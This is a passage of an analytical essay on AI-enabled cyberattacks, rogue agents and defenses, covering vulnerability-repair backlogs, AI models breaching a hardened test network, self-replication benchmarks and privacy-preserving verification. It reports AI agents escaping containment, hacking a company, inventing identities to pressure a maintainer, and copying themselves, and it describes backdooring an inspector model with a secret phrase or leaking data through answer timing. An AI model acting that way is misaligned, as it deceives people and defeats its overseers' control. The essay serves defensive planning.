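Defenders have found software flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what its models find, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed it. The figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

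| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Published in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs to the ledger. The ledger probably understates the repairs, because Anthropic did not update it from May until about September and partners may have made repairs to their own products that it doesn't list. Even if the true number of repairs were ten times higher, it would be less than 6 percent of the findings.

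The difference comes from the limited attention of the people who maintain the software, not from the price of AI. At $152 per task, the average in DARPA's final, handling all 37,966 findings would cost about $5.8 million, which is little for companies of this size. But maintainers have to decide whether a reported flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it, and whether the proposed repair breaks anything. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as security flaws. Anthropic has marked another 1,654 findings as duplicates. It says 94.2 percent of its findings are genuine, but Garrity asks how that figure accounts for the duplicates and the withdrawn findings.

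In September, only 2,096 findings in the ledger were marked as reported to maintainers, so maintainers did not yet know about most of the flaws. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is even better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). A better model will mostly add to the backlog unless someone speeds up the stages after discovery.

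Organizations with plenty of engineers are doing better. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in the previous month. So AI helps defenders repair software on a large scale when they have enough people to handle the reports.

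### An attack that nobody was watching

The clearest evidence on offense is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests, the institute had left a weak route for AI models to find. This time it left none, followed many standard defensive practices and had the NCSC review the design. It gave each model only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

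Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. It was also struck by how the two Astra models succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier tests. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had come out only in July.

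*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the conditions that limit what follows from this. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions from helping with hacking. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly that of an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways in than a real company's network but also less to search through. One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons.

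Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, that could notice an intruder and throw it out. Suppose that such a team has a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. Then:

chance of going unnoticed = 0.9^hours

If a security team had a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder each hour, GPT-6 Astra would have gone unnoticed in about 1 percent of runs at its median time, and GPT-6.2 Astra in about 20 percent. In the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the chance of going unnoticed would have been 57 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, and a faster intruder might also be easier to notice. But the example shows that a security team could have stopped most of the attacks that succeeded without one, and that attackers benefit a lot from speed alone.

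Real attacks provide some evidence of how easy AI agents are to notice. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* describes a case investigated by Google in which an agent tested its permissions 27 times in 23 seconds, much faster than a person would. The NCSC considers such agents noisy and detectable at present but expects them to become stealthier. Agents can also be very quick. In several attacks that Microsoft traced to a group aligned with China, the intruders had privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact.

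Strong defenses still stop the best models some of the time. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the UK institute calls its own results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or better tools might help the models further.

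So far, most attackers have not needed original research. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. Owners could have removed many of these weaknesses years ago. The attackers use cheap AI models and software designed for testing defenses. These tools give them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, but let them try more targets in less time.

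### Forty-three days

A software flaw stays dangerous until the owner of each affected computer installs the repair. Before that, someone has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release the repair. The release can temporarily raise the risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Organizations are slow to repair known flaws in their software, and they have become slower. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for this year on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median time to install a repair rose from 32 days to 43, and organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on the list. Heaton also cites the security company Checkmarx, which found that the median time between the announcement of a flaw and its first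 use by attackers fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two. If both figures are roughly right, attackers often have about six weeks to use a publicly known flaw before it is repaired.

Faster discovery lengthens the list of flaws that are open at any moment. When flaws arrive at a steady rate:

known but unrepaired flaws = new flaws per day × days to repair

Suppose the city learns of ten flaws a month in its own systems and takes 43 days to repair each. It then has about 14 known, unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI helps researchers find flaws ten times as fast and the city still takes 43 days to repair each, it will have about 143. To get back to 14, it has to repair each one in a little over four days.

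The US government has come to a similar conclusion. Since June 2026 it has required federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days (iTnews, *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*). In October, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and agencies had until that Thursday to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A government has less power to impose such deadlines on a small manufacturer with one part-time technician than on its own agencies.

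Attackers do not exploit every open flaw. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the standard public catalog of flaws to Anthropic, and it knows of only two that attackers have used. But defenders do not know in advance which flaws attackers will use, and trying hundreds of them costs an attacker less every year.

The situation is worst for old industrial equipment. A power station cannot restart its turbine controller every three days, and the manufacturer of a twenty-year-old pump may no longer supply software fixes. Such machines were fairly safe while few people had the skill or patience to attack them. Ampyx Cyber cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach over the internet. It advises owners to stop trying to match the attackers' speed and instead put these systems behind a single well-guarded entrance. This seems right, because an owner can take a pump off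 the internet in an afternoon even if nobody will fix its software. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC likewise told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

INL goes further and argues that staying ahead of determined attackers through superior digital skill "has a ceiling", which AI may be bringing closer. If so, some protection has to come from outside the computer. A spring-loaded valve that opens at a set pressure will protect a boiler whatever commands an intruder sends to the controller. The city could likewise fit each interceptor with a mechanical stop that prevents it from pointing at the hospital.

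### Who gains from AI in software

At the end of 2026, attackers seem to be gaining more from AI than most defenders are. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees, and expects AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defenses struggle to keep pace. His argument starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Besides technical solutions, defenders need a budget, permission to interrupt other people's work and someone to take the blame if a repair fails, and AI provides none of these.

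The record of 2026 supports Chismon, but only from the autumn. By September, software companies had been issuing repairs at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Ampyx Cyber recounts that Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. Defenders had a head start of a few months, which benefited those who installed the new repairs.

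Defenders could gain more in the long run. A company can use AI to search its code before releasing it, so that attackers never see the flaws it finds. Code that nobody changes also has fewer flaws left to find over time. This is the later stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where more searching by both sides leaves the attacker with less. But the model assumes that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it, while real defenders may take 43 days or never repair it. Companies also keep writing new code, with new flaws. Defenders will reach the favorable stage only if they install repairs faster than new flaws appear, or replace the most important old code with code that AI has helped prove correct.

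Defenders have limited time. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. By that measure, criminals could have had something like Mythos Preview around November 2026, when the ledger showed 217 repairs. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's large jump, so defenders may have longer. Even so, giving new models to defenders first gives them a lead of months, and the owners of industrial equipment need years.

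A rogue agent might not have to wait for an open model. If it escaped from the company that developed it, it could be as capable as the defenders' best model on its first day, and early access would have given the defenders no lead over it. They would have to rely on the repairs they had already installed, their greater number of computers, and someone noticing the intruder in time.

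## Stopping an agent that is already loose

The factory example began after the purchasing agent had escaped, earned money and rented computers. Suppose instead that it escaped this morning. It is running on a computer that its owner cannot switch off, and it has no money, no helpers and no drones. The city would much rather someone stopped it this week than have to rely on the interceptors, which are the city's last and most expensive defense.

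### Can an AI system copy itself?

If an agent is on a single computer, whoever runs that computer can turn it off. Copies elsewhere would make the agent harder to stop. *RepliBench*, a set of AISI tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's own files, obtaining computers, obtaining money, and staying in operation. The models tested in 2025 managed many of the components but struggled with some, such as identity checks. In simplified settings, the success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that time AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being asked.

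A model that can do each of the four parts may still fail to complete the whole chain. If it had an independent 60 percent chance at each part, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) therefore tested the whole chain. Models that anyone can download completed it against simple targets, and the leading models did so more often. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviewed RepliBench and another study from 2025, found that neither demonstrated sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as having to pay for computers while avoiding detection. AI systems can evidently copy themselves when nobody is trying hard to stop them, but it is not yet known whether they could survive for months when people are.

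METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much better at engineering than at stealth or at anticipating an opponent. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months, and the companies have since built much stronger models, so the finding about large deployments may already be out of date.

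### Eleven days

Before anyone can stop a loose agent, someone has to notice it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents regained internet access on July 8, and OpenAI discovered their activity after an alert on July 19, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face noticed sooner and announced the intrusion on July 16. It suspected an AI agent but did not learn whose it was until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also used an AI service in its defense, running a Chinese model on its own computers.

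The AISI case that involved Mythos 5 went faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its agents began acting against real people and organizations on July 25, and a security alert exposed them on July 28. AISI ended every test run within an hour of the alert. AISI and OpenAI could both stop their agents once they understood what was happening, because the agents ran on computers they controlled, but the purchasing agent's owner can't stop it that way.

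Future agents may also be harder to notice. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early attempts to gain power are likely to leave obvious traces, but more capable agents may act slowly and make their actions look legitimate. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

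Delay matters because copies can make more copies. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day. After 11 unnoticed days there are 2,048. If the copies multiply by g each day and defenders then remove a fraction f of them, the number falls only if:

f > 1 − 1/g

If the number of copies doubles every day, defenders have to remove more than half of them daily to reduce the total. If they remove 60 percent a day, eliminating 2,048 copies takes about five weeks. If the number doubles only once a week, removing 10 percent a day is enough to reduce it. The figures are invented, but they show why defenders should try to slow the agent's growth as well as hunt for its copies.

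### Money, computers and helpers

The copies need computers, and the agent might turn to fraud to pay for them. Victims of business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, reported losses of about $2.8 billion to the FBI in 2024. An agent that took 5 percent of that would have $140 million a year. Defenders would need $70 billion to match it if they had to spend $500 for every dollar the attacker had, as in the earlier example of a thousand sites. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication used the same kind of fraud as an example and found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents.

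A bank's AI service could detect payments that do not fit an account's stated business. The bank can usually delay a suspicious payment on its own authority, but it needs legal grounds to hold the money for long. Banks already report suspicious customers to national authorities, but no existing channel is fast enough to warn banks in ten countries on the day an agent opens accounts in all of them.

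Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could also notice a group of new accounts that run the same large model day and night, and suspend them for breaking the terms of service. But a legitimate startup might look much the same, and a suspended customer can go to a competitor that knows nothing about the suspension. In the replication tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models did best at obtaining computing power. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if an agent controls significant resources before anyone detects it.

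An agent with money and computers can hire people. Communicating with employees only by email is legal and not especially unusual, so software might find nothing wrong with the crop-sprayer company. The workers may be more likely to notice a problem. One of them might wonder why a crop sprayer needs a camera that recognizes faces. But she needs someone to report it to, and police who know what to do with the report. If the police take her seriously, a judge can authorize a search of the factory. Otherwise the city has to rely on the inspectors who count battery packs in Drexler's plan, a job that no one currently has.

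### Who gives the order?

If all this fails, a government may have to shut down computers that belong to other people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

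The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilize in case it also moved against Taiwan, but if a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and a mistake in the first week might have made the right response impossible by the second. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

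The players also found that the United States had no detailed plan for identifying the affected machines and shutting down only those. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care; communications that an agent could not compromise; and a back channel to China set up in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China's existing national emergency management system could be a foundation for dealing with AI catastrophes.

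Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both mention loss of control. Mentioning it does not establish who may shut down which systems, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes deciding more of this in advance. For accidents, such as trading systems that drive one another out of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a stock exchange. For an agent that fights back, he recommends deliberate, authorized escalation. At the lowest level, defenders would isolate particular machines and deploy AI countermeasures. Next, they would shut down networks and deny the agent computing power. At the highest level, they would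 shut down power stations and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Shutting down the network only contains the agent. Gruetzemacher points out that dormant copies may remain on scattered devices and could spread again if defenders restore the network too early. He therefore wants societies to prepare for a shutdown with backup power and reserves of food and medicine. Preparation also matters because leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one while it could still work.

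Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three drastic measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the internet, and a specialized AI system to hunt the agent. All three have significant limitations and risks. The third, which *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) calls a "hunter-killer" AI, is the closest to Drexler's services. But a hunter that spreads by itself through other people's computers might become a second loose agent. It would be safer if the owners of those computers installed, before the emergency, a bounded version that searches their own machines and reports what it finds.

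### Engineered pathogens

Another agent might try to start a pandemic instead of using drones. Humans could attempt this too, and AI is making it easier for them. AISI's trends report found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Some defenses, such as masks, work equally well whether a human or an AI made the virus. More generally, the post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that defenses able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop people who misuse an obedient one.

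Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* gives monitoring gene synthesis everywhere as an example of how AI could "thwart anything". Many firms that make DNA to order already do some of this. They compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The industry estimates that firms that screen account for about 80 percent of the commercial market.

AI can improve the screening, but in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could also redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening 80 percent of the market with a 97 percent success rate would stop about 78 percent of dangerous orders if attackers chose firms at random. But an attacker who knows which firms do not screen will order from them, with no chance of being caught.

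Most of the protection therefore depends on screening being used everywhere. Improving the AI screener would not get the remaining firms to install it. That would take laws in every country with such a firm, along with rules for the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. Even complete screening would not stop someone who collected a pathogen from an animal or stole it from a freezer. The screening in Drexler's example would block one important route to a pandemic, but defenders would need other measures for the rest.

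They could start by testing sewage for the disease. Ordinary wastewater tests detect particular viruses and would probably miss a new one. Metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches it for anything unfamiliar. The American wastewater network covers more than a hundred million people, but it mostly uses the ordinary tests, and results often take several days. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many infected people.

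The condition for ending an epidemic has the same form as the one for eliminating the agent's copies. If each infected person would infect R others, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections, or more than two thirds if R = 3. Good reusable respirators could prevent many of them, even if nobody has identified the pathogen. But governments stockpile protective equipment mainly for hospital staff, and a city also needs its power-station operators and truck drivers to keep working.

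Cleaner air would help everyone indoors, including people who refuse to wear a mask. In a 2022 British test, lamps emitting far-UVC, ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin, removed about 98 percent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. Ordinary offices are less controlled than a test chamber, and very few have the lamps.

Vaccines arrive last, although AI might design one in hours. In 2020 researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorized a fully tested vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to reduce this to 100 days. If infections started with one person and kept doubling every three days, they would reach the whole human population in that time. Vaccines can therefore end a pandemic only if respirators, clean air and isolation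 have already slowed it.

AI resources in all these positions might well thwart an engineered pandemic. But Drexler's truism assumes they are already in place, and putting them there requires laws, factories and years of installation.

### Cheap drones and cheaper interceptors

The Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers against Ukraine, costs about $35,000 by a common estimate. A Patriot missile can shoot it down but costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much. By 2025 Ukraine was also using small interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each. If the defender needs three of them to stop each Shahed, it spends $7,500, about a fifth of what the attacker spent. The offense-defense balance can thus favor either side by a wide margin, depending on what the defender has bought.

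At $2,500 each, the 2.5 million interceptors that would protect a thousand cities in the earlier example would cost $6.25 billion. A large country could afford this, but it would also have to pay for sensors and crews, which would probably cost more than the interceptors, and replace the interceptors as attack drones improve. Small interceptors also have a short range, so a country can't keep them all in one place and send them wherever an attack comes.

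Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russia shows how little warning defenders may get. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. Interceptors along the Russian border would have made no difference, because the drones took off inside the country. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and by Ukraine's account the truck drivers did not know what they were carrying. It was much like the secret crop-sprayer factory, except that humans planned it.

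Many defenders stop drones by jamming the radio link to the pilot, but this doesn't work on drones that steer themselves. Lasers may help, since a shot from the British DragonFire system costs only about £10, but they need a clear line of sight and can aim at only one drone at a time. Some RAND players wanted physical shutdown switches in commercial robots and drones. These would stop the agent from using other people's machines, but not machines it built itself.

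The council's rules for when the interceptors may fire also need a legal basis, because in many places the police have no general authority to shoot down an aircraft.

### Persuading the guards

People load the interceptors, approve the software updates and hold the passwords. An agent that can't defeat the defenses might persuade one of these people to let it through.

In the most serious part of the AISI incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. People were a good defense here, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

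Better technical defenses will make this route more attractive. Gruetzemacher describes earlier RAND work that would use physical and mathematical limits to close an agent's safer routes, leaving it with risky ones such as persuasion. This helps defenders because a person may refuse or raise the alarm, but a well-defended city should then expect an agent to put most of its effort into persuading the staff.

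How persuasive AI is depends on what it asks people to do. In experiments that AISI and university researchers published in 2025, about 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. But changing someone's opinion about taxes is easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. There is much less evidence about whether an agent could persuade a guard, particularly if it can spend months becoming his friend.

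The usual remedy is to require two people to agree. Suppose 100 technicians can each switch off the interceptors alone, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of persuading any one of them. If it approaches them all, it has a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one. If the city puts them in 50 fixed pairs and both members of a pair must agree, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, assuming the two decide independently. But a forged order from the mayor might convince both, so one of them should have to check it through a separate channel, ideally by talking to the mayor in person.

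Technicians should also report every attempt, including the ones they refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists the manipulation of human operators among seven warning signs of a loss of control. The agent in the example would need dozens of attempts to have a good chance of success, and a report of the first one could expose it. For the most dangerous actions, the city could use hardware that refuses any command without a cryptographic authorization, so that persuading an ordinary technician would achieve nothing.

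The agent could still try to persuade the council to change the rules, perhaps by sponsoring honest-looking studies of the interceptors' cost or befriending a lonely councilor online. The city could require two votes a year apart before dismantling a defense. This would protect it from a sudden panic or a forged emergency, but not from a patient campaign that convinced most of the voters. The city could instead make its defenses legally permanent, but it would give up some of its democracy.

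## Verification without total surveillance

To limit what the agent can build, the inspectors in the factory example need sales records from every battery manufacturer and access to factories in every country that makes battery packs. If the agent can also rent computers and hire people, the inspectors have reason to watch cloud companies and payrolls too, and there is no obvious limit to what else they would have to monitor.

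### The police-state objection

Critics of Drexler's model have concluded that it leads to a totalitarian police state. Governments would have to end people's current freedom to try to build AI systems. They would also have to restrict what people ask of the best AI services, since a service that can design defenses can also design attacks. As technology improved, causing a disaster would take less skill, so the restrictions would have to tighten. The people already in power would control the services and could use them to stay in power.

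This objection applies to any plan that depends on preventing people from building rogue agents. Bostrom (2019) generalizes it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not fear punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing their citizens and cooperating with one another.

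Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom does not say that governments should build this system, but he points out that building it would take years, while the warning of a new danger might come only days ahead. A government that wanted the option would have to build the system early and leave it idle, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch it on.

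Better privacy rules alone do not answer the objection, because the Panopticon already has such rules. It blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and monitors its own officers. It is still frightening because the cameras are everywhere and the government can change the rules.

Drexler argues that inspectors can count battery packs without knowing who is talking to whom. But if a rogue agent could make drones from glass and household batteries, inspectors would have to watch people instead.

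### Sharing an answer without sharing the data

Even a count of battery packs can reveal a manufacturer's customers to its competitors. Structured transparency is meant to give inspectors the count and nothing else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues credit Drexler with the name in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a suitcase without showing the guards what is inside.

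Paperwork usually reveals more than the person checking it needs to know. A doorman who checks a driver's license to confirm that a customer is old enough to enter also sees her address, because a date of birth cut out of the license would prove nothing. If an inspector takes a copy of a manufacturer's customer list, the manufacturer can no longer control what he does with it. An official who checks on the inspector may need to see the list too, which gives a second person the chance to misuse it.

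Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which the city could apply to the battery count:

| Part | In the battery count |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | A computer adds up the sales records without anyone reading them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out one customer's order from the total |
| Input verification | Each record carries the manufacturer's digital signature |
| Output verification | Manufacturers and inspectors can both check the sum |
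| Flow governance | Changing the question requires the consent of the city, the manufacturers and a judge |

Cryptography can help with all five, but a signature proves only who supplied a record. A manufacturer can sign a false record, so someone still has to visit the factory and count.

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler offers a toolkit for cases where inspectors do not know what to count. Suppose the city wants to find the crop-sprayer factory itself. An AI service inside a sealed computer reads every company's leases, payrolls and battery orders, but it can report only companies that match an agreed description of a threat, and it leaves out their names. Investigators may then ask 20 questions a month. They may ask about battery orders but not about employees' politics, and they see only the last 90 days of records. To learn a company's name, they need permission from both a judge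 and a council committee, and either can withdraw it later. Strong evidence gives investigators more access, much as it would justify a subpoena.

These limits also slow the search. Suppose the region has 100,000 companies, one of which is the agent's, and the AI service wrongly flags one innocent company in a thousand. The investigators then have about 100 innocent companies to check along with the agent's. At one question per company, checking them all takes five months, and the agent may have its drones by then. A more accurate service would help more than a larger allowance of questions, because it would find the factory sooner while bothering fewer innocent people.

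### An inspector with two answers

Rival states have even more to hide from each other than companies do. Suppose that North and South, the two countries in the missile example, agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and North wants to check South's largest data center. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that an AI model could act as a trusted third party in cases like this, provided that the parties tightly control what goes in and what comes out. An inspection might go as follows:

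1. North and South agree on a model, the exact question, the records it may read, and two permitted answers, "compliant" and "not compliant".
2. They install the model in a sealed machine that has no network connection or permanent storage.
3. South supplies the data center's code, activity logs and power readings.
4. The model compares these with the rule and produces an answer. A separate, simple program blocks any output except the two permitted answers.
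5. Both countries receive the answer. They then cut the power, which erases what the machine has read.

North never sees South's records, and South cannot edit the answer. But both countries have to trust the machine and what goes into it, and each has ways to cheat:

| | How South could cheat | How North could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Add a circuit that always produces "compliant" | Hide a transmitter or a memory chip |
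| **Software** | Train the model to approve any logs that contain a secret phrase | Train the model to encode South's secrets in its answers |
| **Input data** | Supply logs from a different, innocent data center | Demand records that the rule does not require |

If South builds the machine, it can be sure there is no hidden transmitter, but North cannot be sure it can trust the answers. South could build ten identical machines and let North choose nine at random to take apart. If South had tampered with one, the tampering would have only a 10 percent chance of going undetected, assuming North can recognize a tampered chip. Shumailov and colleagues imagine checking the hardware against its blueprints with X-rays and putting it in a cage that blocks radio signals. They add that the secure mode of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does not guarantee that the data the chip has processed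 is erased, so operators would have to isolate the chip and switch it off and on.

If the countries choose a public model as the inspector, both can examine it, but South can also practice on its own copy until it finds logs that fool the model. The model may make mistakes, too. When Shumailov and colleagues asked one of Google's 2024 models to check solutions to a coloring puzzle, it recognized only 14 percent of the correct ones. It succeeded more often at writing a program to check them. Models have improved greatly since then, but an inspector should still leave exact calculations to ordinary programs.

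False input data is the most serious weakness, because even a perfect inspector will report "compliant" if it reads false logs. Auditors of AI companies face the same problem. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) warns that a company could delete a model's records or swap the audited model for another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a defense against swapping: secure hardware publishes digital fingerprints of the model and the test along with the result. This would show North which model the machine had examined, but not whether South had another model elsewhere.

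The answers themselves reveal little, but they add up. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so:

bits revealed ≤ number of answers

If North could choose a new question each time, it could ask whether South has more than 500,000 chips, then more than 750,000, and so on. Twenty such answers would reveal the exact number, up to a million, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A fixed question reveals much less. If everyone is already 99 percent sure that South will pass each monthly inspection, each answer provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, and a year of answers provides about one bit.

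This calculation counts only the words of the answer. If North could distinguish a thousand possible arrival times for the answer, the timing could carry almost ten more bits, so the machine should always answer at a set time. A model that North had corrupted could also leak a 256-bit encryption key through 256 daily answers. But about half of those answers would accuse South of cheating, and South would know that the accusations were false.

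Honest mistakes are more likely to cause trouble. If the inspector wrongly answers "not compliant" in 1 percent of daily inspections, an innocent South will fail three or four times a year, and it will have nothing to rebut because the verdict gives no reasons. A failure should therefore lead to a visit from human inspectors, not an ultimatum.

Ideally, verification would not require trusting a model at all. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, but it works best for claims that a computer can check exactly. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines claims that depend on an outside judgment, such as a physician's, and notes that mathematicians have proved limits on how short such checks can be, even when nothing is secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*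 (2026) presents a way to check that a server ran the promised model, which requires little computation. The method detects only models that behave quite differently from the promised one, and it does not cover training, which is what North most wants to check.

### Lessons from warheads

Rival states have accepted limited inspections before. Drexler points out that Washington and Moscow agreed to surveillance flights over each other's military sites, with limits on the number of flights and on the cameras. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. At a missile base, inspectors could count the warheads on a single missile without learning their design.

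Warheads in storage are harder to count. Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand (2013), in *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring*, proposed attaching an electronic tag and seal to each one, so that the other country could follow its movements in a database. They ran into the same difficulty as North and South. The host must be sure that the tag will not leak secrets or endanger the weapon, and the inspectors must be sure that it sends true data. Inspectors have more to worry about if the host builds the tags, but the host may never accept tags that the inspectors build. Brotz and colleagues assumed that the host would build them and that inspectors could take away a random sample of tags to examine, perhaps destroying them. They concluded that inspectors would still have to visit the sites, because even a well-designed database might not match reality.

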